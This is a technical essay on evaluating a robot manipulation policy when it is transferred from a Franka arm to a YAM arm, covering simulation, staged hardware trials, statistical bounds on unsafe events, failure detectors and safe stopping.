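World models err in both directions, so no standard discount can correct their predicted success rates. Veo's were too low, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks too easy. In *DreamTrue* (2026), one cause of excess optimism was that the baseline models tended to show failed grasps as completed tasks. Better training cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator. Too little computation can also cause errors. With only two rounds of refinement per prediction, some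 world models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real order.

These studies compare several policies on one body, but a team moving a policy wants to compare one policy on two bodies. A simulator error that affects every policy equally on a Franka may affect them by a different amount on a YAM. If the simulator leaves out play in the gears, and the YAM has more of it, the simulated YAM will look too good relative to the simulated Franka. A high correlation across policies on one body therefore doesn't show that the simulator can predict how much worse a policy will perform on another.

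This also limits what we can conclude from high scores on simulated new bodies. *OmniAct* (2026) reports 63.0% success over 2,000 simulated episodes with unseen robots, about five percentage points more than the next best method. That is good evidence that the policy copes with varied geometry, but we can't assume a real arm would succeed 63% of the time.

A world model can also predict a policy's success rate accurately but be wrong about how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) compared seven world models with a physics simulator and found that the models got the frequency of particular failures wrong by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. A team needs those frequencies to judge which failures are dangerous.

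### Contact, cables and cloth

Contact is hard to simulate because a small error can change the outcome. In the earlier grip example, the fingers could hold 2 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.5. If the simulator uses that value but the real coefficient is 0.4, the real fingers can hold only 1.6 kg, so a 1.8 kg jar would stay in the simulated gripper and fall from the real one. Errors in friction matter less for light, rigid objects. When Li, Hsu and colleagues varied the mass of an empty drink can and the friction of the fingers, success rates changed by at most 15%, and the simulator still ranked the policies well.

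Description files rarely include the cables that often run along the outside of an arm to its camera and gripper. A cable that pulls sideways with 3 N at 50 cm from a joint adds 1.5 N·m of torque, which shifts the hand by about 7.5 mm if the servo gain is 100 N·m per radian. A constant correction won't remove this error, because the pull changes with the arm's posture and the cable can snag.

Cloth and other soft objects are hard to simulate because they can bend in so many ways, and their motion depends on stiffness and friction that usually haven't been measured. It is still possible to build a useful model of a particular object. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) did this and found correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real performance on three tasks. However, each new kind of object would need its own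 model.

World models don't require anyone to enter these properties by hand, but they learn from video, which doesn't show forces. A firm grip and a weak one can look identical until the object slips. In *RoboWorld* (2026), generated scenes were usually stable until the robot touched something, and then objects sometimes disintegrated or changed shape. Veo once made a new object appear while the gripper was handling another.

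World models may also miss the effects of weak motors and cable drag. Veo receives the robot's target poses, so it will tend to show the arm reaching them. A physics simulator can show the arm falling short if an engineer has entered the right motor strength.

### A simulation sequence for the Franka and the YAM

A physics simulator is the better starting point for the move from Franka to YAM because it can load both arms. It should use the same conversion code and settings files that the real YAM will use. If the simulator has its own copy of the settings, the simulated arm may work while the real one loads the wrong statistics.

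**Replay known actions.** The engineer sends recorded commands to the simulated Franka and compares its path with the recorded one. If $x_t$ is the real hand position at step $t$ and $x'_t$ the simulated one, the average error is

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t - x'_t\rVert.$$

The engineer then adjusts the simulated stiffness and damping until $L$ stops falling. Copying the real controller's gains may not be enough. When Li, Hsu and colleagues did that, the simulated hand missed a can that the real one had grasped. The YAM needs its own recordings, which the engineer can make with the policy off, during the movements that measure its delay and stiffness.

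The software sweeps the reachable space by moving the simulated YAM through many postures and checking each for joint limits and for collisions with the arm itself, the table and the camera stand. Ten angles for each of six joints give a million postures, but on a joint with a range of 270° the angles are still 30° apart. A step that size moves a hand 60 cm from the joint by about 31 cm, so the sweep can miss collisions between postures. The engineer should therefore also test the recorded hand paths used to check the inverse kinematics for collisions, in much smaller steps.

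The engineer should run **paired trials**, in which the policy attempts the marker task on both simulated arms, with the marker, cup, cameras and hand starting in the same places. Both trials in a pair can also use the same random noise, from which π0.5 builds its actions, although the arms' joint angles can't match. If the simulated Franka does much worse than the real Franka is known to do, the engineer should fix the simulator before interpreting the YAM's results.

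Suppose the Franka succeeds from 170 of 200 starts and the YAM from 130. Both succeed from 120, only the Franka from 50, and only the YAM from 10. The 50 starts where only the Franka succeeds are the ones to examine. If they cluster at the far edge of the table, the YAM probably can't reach far enough. If they are spread evenly, the gripper's appearance or the command conversion is a more likely cause.

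**The engineer repeats the trials with different masses, delays and camera poses.** For example, the gripper might be 20% heavier, commands might arrive 0.2 seconds late, or the camera might be 2 cm out of place. The ranges should reflect the uncertainty in measurements on the real YAM. Camera position deserves particular attention because changing it did much more harm than changing the lighting in Li, Hsu and colleagues' tests, both in simulation and on the real robot. Some runs should combine changes, because a delay that a soft arm tolerates can make a stiff one oscillate. For each run, the software should record success, the smallest clearance, the highest joint speed and the largest contact force.

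### What simulation can rule out

Simulation is most reliable for checking geometry. If the YAM's description file has passed the self-prediction test, the sweep can rule out joint-limit violations, self-collisions and collisions with fixed furniture on the paths it checked. This holds only if the clearance exceeds the remaining error in the arm's measured position. Replay can rule out wrong units, frames and normalization statistics, provided the real robot uses the same code and files.

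Simulation gives only an indication of how often the robot will drop things, squeeze too hard, snag a cable or hurt someone it touches, because these hazards depend on forces that the simulator estimates or ignores. If a thousand simulated runs produce no collisions, the simulated collision rate is probably below about 0.3%, but that limit doesn't apply to a real arm with a cable that the simulator leaves out.

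A hazard that appears in simulation is worth taking seriously. In one of Veo's generated scenes, a policy told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside. Choromanski and colleagues then recreated the scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour from the real robot. A lack of hazards in simulation is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe, because a world model that shows grasps succeeding when they would fail in reality may also leave out an accident.

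### Correcting a simulated estimate with a few real trials

A few real trials can correct the simulator's average error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run some starts both in simulation and on the real robot, and use the differences to adjust a much larger set of simulated results. In its simplest form, the estimate is

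$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - f_i),$$

where $f$ is a simulated result, $y$ is the real result from the same start, $N$ is the number of extra simulated runs and $n$ the number of pairs.

Suppose the simulated YAM succeeds in 720 of 1,000 runs, or 72%. The engineer then picks 20 more starts at random and tries each one in simulation and on the real arm. The simulated arm succeeds from 15 and the real arm from 11. The average difference is −4/20, or −20 percentage points, and adding it to 72% gives a corrected estimate of 52%.

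The real trials alone would have given 55%, with a standard error of about 11 points. Whether the simulation improves on that depends on how often it gives the same result as the real arm from the same start. If the real arm's 11 successes were all among the simulated arm's 15, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 9 points, roughly what 30 real trials alone would give. But if the arm succeeded from five starts only in simulation and from one only in reality, the standard error is 12 points, and the engineer would get a more precise estimate from the real trials alone.

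Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a real Franka picking up varied objects, using 60 paired trials at a time. When simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, their method needed over 25% fewer real trials for an equally precise result. The reduction was over 20% at a correlation of 0.59, and there was none at −0.05. Running more simulations soon stopped helping because the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of pairs. To match simulated and real scores more closely, they used the same random seed in both settings and averaged the scores from 20 simulated starts within a 2 cm square around each real one.

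The engineer has to choose the real starts at random, because picking convenient ones, with the marker close to the arm, would bias the correction. The engineer also can't reuse a correction measured on the Franka for the YAM, because the simulator's error may differ between the two arms.

The same formula works for collisions, but if the real arm hits something once in 200 attempts, 20 paired trials will probably include none. The correction would then miss any collisions that the simulator fails to predict, so the number of real trials has to depend on how rare and how harmful the failure is.

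## Staged trials on hardware, and when to stop the robot

A simulator can't show how hard the real YAM will press or whether its cable will snag, so engineers have to test for both on the arm itself. They can limit the damage by adding one hazard at a time: motion, then contact, then speed, and finally people.

### Five stages

With the motors off, a colleague supports the YAM and moves it by hand toward the marker. The policy receives live images and joint readings, and the software logs the policy's commands without sending them to the arm. The YAM passes this stage when its settings match the checked record, the logged commands point toward the marker from every starting position, and the stop button cuts power to the motors.

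The next trial is slow motion in free space. The engineer runs the self-prediction test, then gives the policy control with each step reduced to a tenth of its size. A virtual floor 10 cm above the table keeps the hand from touching anything while it follows the marker. The trial passes only if the hand stays where the self-model predicts, the joints settle without vibrating, and the arm stops within the distance the team calculated beforehand. The policy may hesitate because the motion in its demonstrations was always faster, so hesitation alone isn't a failure at this stage.

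For the third stage, the team switches to soft objects (a foam marker, a paper cup and a foam sheet on the table) and sets the lowest grip force. A kitchen scale under the foam roughly measures how hard the hand presses; a reading of 2 kg is about 20 newtons. The scale can measure steady pressing but reacts too slowly to register impacts. The arm passes if its forces stay under limits the team chose in advance and if the gripper opens on command.

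The team brings back the real marker and cup and runs the arm at normal speed, with everyone behind a barrier. The settings are now frozen, and these are the trials that count as evidence. The arm passes if it reaches the required success rate and stays within the limit on unsafe events, both of which the team wrote down before starting.

No one should work near the new arm before then, or before the team has recalculated its contact limits. The first sessions should involve one trained person, reduced speed and a colleague at the stop button. To pass, the arm must stay within its contact limits and stop every time someone enters its path. The team should keep logging afterwards, since a few sessions without incident are weak evidence that the arm is safe.

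| What goes wrong | Where the work resumes |
|---|---|
| A command has the wrong direction or size | Motors off |
| A limit fails to act, or the stop button works late | Motors off |
| Someone changes the weights, gripper, camera mount or settings | Motors off |
| The hand isn't where the self-model predicts, or a joint vibrates | Slow motion in free space |
| The robot presses too hard, or crushes or drops something | Soft objects |
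| A person gets too close before the arm slows | Behind the barrier |
| The hand misses the marker but touches nothing else | Same stage, as an ordinary task failure |

### How many clean trials are enough

The team has to define an unsafe event before the counted trials begin. Contact above the force limit, a hand outside the workspace and a dropped load are obvious candidates. Any press of the stop button to prevent harm should count too.

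Suppose each attempt independently has a chance $p$ of an unsafe event. The chance of $n$ clean attempts in a row is $(1-p)^n$, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a policy completes 20 trials with no unsafe event, the 95% upper confidence bound on its unsafe-event rate is 13.9%. A policy that does something unsafe in one of every eight attempts on average would still complete 20 trials without an unsafe event about 7% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level takes 299 trials with no unsafe event, or 473 if the team plans to tolerate one.

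At two minutes each, 299 trials take about ten hours, which is feasible. But a robot that makes 100 attempts a day with a 1% rate of unsafe events would average one such event a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 29,956 clean trials, or about 1,000 hours. A few hundred trials can expose a dangerous policy, but they can't show that a policy is safe enough to work beside people without other protection.

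Success rates need exact intervals too. The usual formula adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, so for 20 successes in 20 attempts it gives 100% with no uncertainty. The exact interval, from the binomial distribution, runs from 83% to 100%. For 15 successes in 20, it runs from 51% to 91%. *AnyRank* (2026), which develops tests for ranking policies, warns that robotics papers typically rely on large-sample approximations even though hardware budgets often allow too few trials for these to be accurate.

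The same problem arises when a team has only a few robots. In *Measuring Cross-Embodiment Transfer Without Fooling Yourself*, one claim about five arms had a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.28, which excludes zero, but an exact test gave p = 0.0625. That is the smallest p-value the test can give with five arms, because all five would change in the same direction by chance one time in 16. Repeating the runs on those arms wouldn't add independent evidence.

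#### Paired starts and early stopping

Comparing two versions of a robot's software is more precise when both are tried from the same starting positions. Suppose a team tests an old and a new way of converting commands, running each from the same 30 positions. Both succeed from 12, both fail from 8, only the new version succeeds from 9, and only the old one from 1. An exact test that ignores the pairing compares 21 successes with 13 and gives p = 0.067. An exact test on the ten positions where the outcomes differed, the only ones that can distinguish the versions, gives p = 0.021. To reproduce a starting position, the operator can overlay its saved photograph on the live camera image. The operator should also toss a coin before each pair of trials to decide which version goes first, so that fading daylight or warming motors don't favour one of them.

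Teams often check results as they go and stop once the difference seems convincing, which makes false positives more likely. If two versions are equally good and a team runs an ordinary one-sided 5% test after every start where their outcomes differ, it has a nearly 10% chance of declaring a winner within 20 such starts.

A sequential test allows for this. A simple one works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. The team multiplies the stake by 1.5 each time only the new version succeeds, and by 0.5 each time only the old one does. If the versions are equally good, the stake's expected value stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can stop as soon as it reaches 20. Eight wins in a row are enough, but nine wins and one loss leave the stake at 19.2, although the fixed test above would have accepted that result.

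A better sequential test needs fewer trials to decide between two policies. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents one for trials scored as success or failure. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that sequential tests saved 25 to 35% of the evaluations in simulated comparisons, and that scores with partial credit could save more. These tests only compare policies, so a separate rule should end the trials at once if someone might get hurt.

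#### Trials that don't count

Domae and colleagues recommend reporting the trials used to improve a system separately from those used to measure it. Suppose a team tries eight settings ten times each, and all eight have a true success rate of 50%. There is a 78% chance that at least one setting succeeds seven or more times. If the team picks that setting and reports its score, it will overstate the true success rate because of luck, so the chosen setting needs new trials.

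The count of clean trials also starts again after a repair, because the earlier trials tested a different set-up. However, repeated restarts give an unsafe policy more chances to pass by luck. A policy with a 1% unsafe rate has about a 5% chance of completing 299 clean trials. If the repairs do nothing and the team starts over after each failure, the policy has about a 40% chance of passing within ten tries. The record should therefore include every restart.

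These bounds hold only for the conditions the team sampled. If every trial takes place on a tidy table in daylight, the 1% bound applies only to tidy tables in daylight. Suppose cluttered tables make up 5% of real use and always lead to an unsafe event. The overall rate could then be almost 6%, despite 299 trials without an unsafe event. The team should draw the starting positions, objects and lighting at random from those it expects in use, and restrict the robot to those conditions.

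### Detecting a failure while the robot works

A robot that has passed every stage will still fail sometimes, and a failure detector may let it stop first. *SAFE* (2025) uses a small network that takes a VLA's internal features as input and outputs a failure score at every step. On unfamiliar tasks in simulation, a failed attempt got a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time. In tests on a real Franka doing 13 tasks, the detector raised alarms after the policy froze or an object slipped from the gripper.

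The alarm limit usually comes from conformal prediction. In its simplest form, an engineer records the highest score in each of 19 successful attempts and sets the limit at the largest of these scores. If the next successful attempt comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it causes a false alarm 5% of the time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses a version whose limit changes during an attempt. Conformal prediction guarantees the false alarm rate here, but not the rate of missed failures. The guarantee also doesn't carry over from the Franka to the YAM, so the 19 successes have to come from the YAM.

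In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues trained a failure detector on the part of each failed attempt before the failure. On a real robot, it caught 47.6% of failures in time on familiar tasks and 25.8% on tasks left out of training, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would average about 20% at best, so the detector gave little useful warning on new tasks. An alarm at the moment of failure also counted as in time, although the arm would still need to brake.

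The method sets limits that control both false alarms and missed failures. In 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the target, it reported that no limit could meet both requirements, which is useful to know before deployment. Where it did set a limit, that limit always met both requirements on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm requirement in 40 to 86% of those runs, compared with at most 21% for earlier methods.

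The meaning of an alarm depends on how often the robot fails. If $\pi$ is the failure rate, $\beta$ the share of failures detected and $\alpha$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

If a robot fails in 20% of attempts, and a detector catches 60% of those failures but also raises an alarm in 15% of successes, half of its alarms are real. For an unsafe event that happens in 1% of attempts, about one in 26 of the same detector's alarms would be real, and operators would soon learn to ignore them.

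#### Changes that mislead a detector

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real SO-101 arms. A detector fitted to one task ranked failures above successes 62% of the time on that task. On another task with a different policy version, this fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The arm hadn't changed, and a new body would probably make the ranking worse. Moving the alarm threshold can't improve the ranking, because it doesn't change the runs' scores.

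To fix this, they refit the detector's last layer after each attempt, using only whether the attempt succeeded, which raised the figure to 65.6%. They started the detector with 15 runs on the SO-101. A team could do the same on the YAM, but the detector would still be weakest during the first attempts on the new arm.

They also found that in one simulated task suite, failed attempts always ran to the time limit, so a detector could flag every failure from elapsed time alone, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They therefore compared scores only up to the length of the task's shortest recorded attempt.

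Other detectors use the commands instead of the network's features. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trains a detector partly on signs such as tiny movements, which suggest a frozen policy, and disagreement between overlapping action chunks, which suggests an erratic one. *ActProbe* (2026) uses similar signals and reports earlier warnings than *SAFE*, but Podolinsky and colleagues ranked *SAFE* higher when they tested both on unfamiliar simulated tasks. Each study reports better results for its own kind of detector, so a team should compare them on recordings from its own robot.

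A policy can also move smoothly while doing the wrong thing, so *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) pairs a detector for erratic motion with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two scores crosses its limit. Combining detectors can catch more failures, but it can also raise more false alarms. If each of two limits has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate can reach 10%.

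Harmless changes can also set off alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) gives the example of a new background colour. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026), a warning signal inside OpenVLA weakened when the camera shook and often appeared in runs where nothing was wrong.

#### Detectors on an unfamiliar robot

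The clearest tests on new bodies involve detectors that judge images. For *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model on simulated failures and altered recordings from BridgeData V2, a dataset from a WidowX arm. On a real UR5 arm, its judgments of whether a step had succeeded were correct in 77% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o did equally well without that training. *Guardian* compares images from before and after each step, so it can trigger a retry but can't prevent a collision during the step.

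In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated failures to spot errors during a movement and suggest corrections. The model improved the performance of three VLAs on simulated tasks by up to 22.6% on average. The researchers report that it also generalizes to other robot bodies. These results are encouraging, but the improvement was measured only in simulation and combines the effects of detection and correction.

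There is no comparable evidence for detectors that read a VLA's internal features. *SAFE* fitted separate detectors for different robots and says it isn't clear how well one would generalize between bodies. *Foresight* (2026) uses a world model's features instead, which suits a team that rents a policy online and can't see its internal features. However, the world model may be too slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

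### Alarms on self-prediction error

A change in the body itself may show up sooner as self-prediction error. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small crane with three motors and a swinging payload. One network predicts the crane's next state from the operator's commands and recent motion. The software divides each prediction error by the network's predicted uncertainty, so errors count for less when uncertainty is high. A second network estimates properties such as motor strength from the last 3.2 seconds of motion. Either a large prediction error or a shift in the estimated properties can trigger an alarm.

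The researchers recorded 240 runs with five operators. Eighty were normal, 40 included a collision with the payload or cable, and 120 had one motor slowed or stopped. Average precision, which is higher when a detector catches more faults with fewer false alarms, was 0.93 with motion-capture data and 0.77 with cameras alone. A random signal would score 0.17. Prediction error was better than the estimated properties at revealing collisions and stopped motors, but worse at revealing mild weakness. With cameras alone, the system identified the faulty motor in 88% of cases.

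Those estimates took about four seconds to settle after a motor weakened, which is soon enough to schedule a repair but far too late to protect a hand in the arm's path. The study covers only one machine, with a simulator tuned to it. The researchers also say that a harmless change in working conditions could cause false alarms. A team using such an alarm on the YAM should therefore record normal runs there, and do so again after fitting a new gripper.

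### Limits that don't need to recognise a failure

Limits on speed, force and workspace are better suited to protecting people, because they act on what the arm is doing, regardless of the cause. They should run on a safety controller separate from the policy's computer, so that if that computer crashes, the limits still apply. They should cover the elbow as well as the hand.

A workspace limit has to act before the hand reaches the boundary. If the controller takes $t_d$ to react and the arm slows at a rate $a$, the hand travels

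$$d = v\,t_d + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 1 m/s², a hand moving at 0.25 m/s needs about 6 cm to stop, and one moving at 0.6 m/s needs 24 cm. A boundary that worked during the slow stage may therefore be far too close at normal speed.

Engineers can test these limits by sending commands that deliberately exceed them, or by driving the hand slowly into a force gauge. This takes minutes, whereas finding rare policy failures takes hundreds of trials. But a robot can stay within the limits and still do the wrong thing, such as pouring coffee over a keyboard slowly, gently and well inside its workspace. A failure detector is useful for such cases.

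### When stopping is the hazard

Freezing or cutting the power is a reasonable response for an empty-handed arm bolted to a table. A walking robot has to keep moving to avoid a fall. In a simple model that keeps its centre of mass at a constant height $h$, a robot moving at speed $v$ can come to rest over its next foothold only if it places the foot about

$$v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of its centre of mass. At 1 m/s with $h$ = 0.9 m, that is 30 cm. If the software locks the joints in mid-stride, the foot may never get there. A safer stop finishes the step, lowers the body to a stable crouch or a seat, and only then cuts the power. The people nearby still need room, because a robot with a failed leg motor may fall anyway.

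An arm can drop its load by braking too hard. In the earlier grip example, two fingers could hold up to 20 newtons, enough for a 1.8 kg jar at rest. If the arm brakes sideways at 6 m/s², the fingers have to resist both gravity and the deceleration:

$$m\sqrt{g^2 + a^2} = 1.8\sqrt{9.81^2 + 6^2} \approx 20.7\ \text{N}.$$

The jar slips out even though the robot stopped exactly as its software commanded. With gentler braking, the robot would keep hold of the jar but need more distance to stop, so the team also has to lower the carrying speed.

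Cutting the power may also make a gripper drop what it is holding, if it needs power to grip. But if the fingers have closed on someone's hand, the gripper should let go. The safety controller needs a way to distinguish these cases, such as a pressure sensor or a release button within reach. Some tasks can't be paused safely. If a robot freezes while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing, so the robot has to tilt the jug back before it stops.

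Engineers should therefore choose a stop for each situation and test it at the worst moment, with the heaviest load at full reach or one foot in the air. *RESCUE* (2026) applies a similar principle to failure detectors, whose warnings are of little use, even when accurate, if the response makes matters worse. It returns the robot to saved states, tries different interventions, and compares what it takes to complete the task after each.

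### The record to keep

Domae and colleagues propose an 11-item report card that lets readers see how much work went into a success rate. They filled in part of one for OpenVLA on a Franka. The published sources reported 10 to 150 demonstrations per task and described how the model was updated, but didn't report the number of adaptation trials, the resets or the robot time.

Here is a card for the move from Franka to YAM. **It is an illustration: the robots and policy are real, but the trials and their results are invented.**

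| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Source robot and setting | Franka Panda, Robotiq 2F-85, wrist and external cameras; π0.5 with further training on DROID |
| Target robot | YAM with its own gripper, wrist and external cameras; marker and cup on a table |
| Shared structure | The policy's trained weights |
| Modified components | Fingertip conversion for joint readings and commands; a small adapter in the network |
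| Target-robot data | 20 demonstrations and 64 tuning trials |
| Model updates | Adapter only; all other weights frozen |
| Calibration and setup | Joint zeros, fingertip offset and both cameras measured; 15 commands per second; 6 hours of work |
| Real-robot operation | 19 hours of robot time; counted trials restarted once, after repair of a loose gripper mount |
| Safety, intervention and recovery | Tuning: 3 operator stops and 1 contact above the limit. Evaluation: no unsafe events in 299 trials (upper bound 1.0%); 11 detector stops, 8 of them resumed without help |
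| Evaluation trials | 299 random starts, three cups, one room in daylight; 203 successes (68%, exact interval 62 to 73%) |
| Failure causes | 41 slips, 22 cups out of reach, 19 misjudged marker positions, 14 overshoots from late commands |

The last entry indicates what to try next. Moving the YAM's base might bring the 22 distant cups within reach, which more demonstrations won't do. New finger pads might prevent some of the slips. After either change, the arm would go back to the first stage with a new count.

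Domae and colleagues also propose an adaptation curve, which plots success against one measure of effort on the target robot, such as demonstrations, trials or human interventions. They could draw a full curve for MOTIF, which reports results for several numbers of demonstrations. For Track2Act, which predicts how objects should move, they had only two points, one without a policy trained on the target robot and one with a policy trained on 400 recordings from it. That isn't enough to tell whether most of the gain came from the first 20 recordings or the last 200.

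The choice of axis affects which method appears to take less work. A plot against demonstrations leaves out the six hours of calibration in the illustrative card, so a team comparing methods should also plot against total hours. Each point on the curve needs fresh trials. With 10 successes in 20 attempts, the exact interval runs from 27% to 73%, and a curve through a few such points can easily rise by chance.
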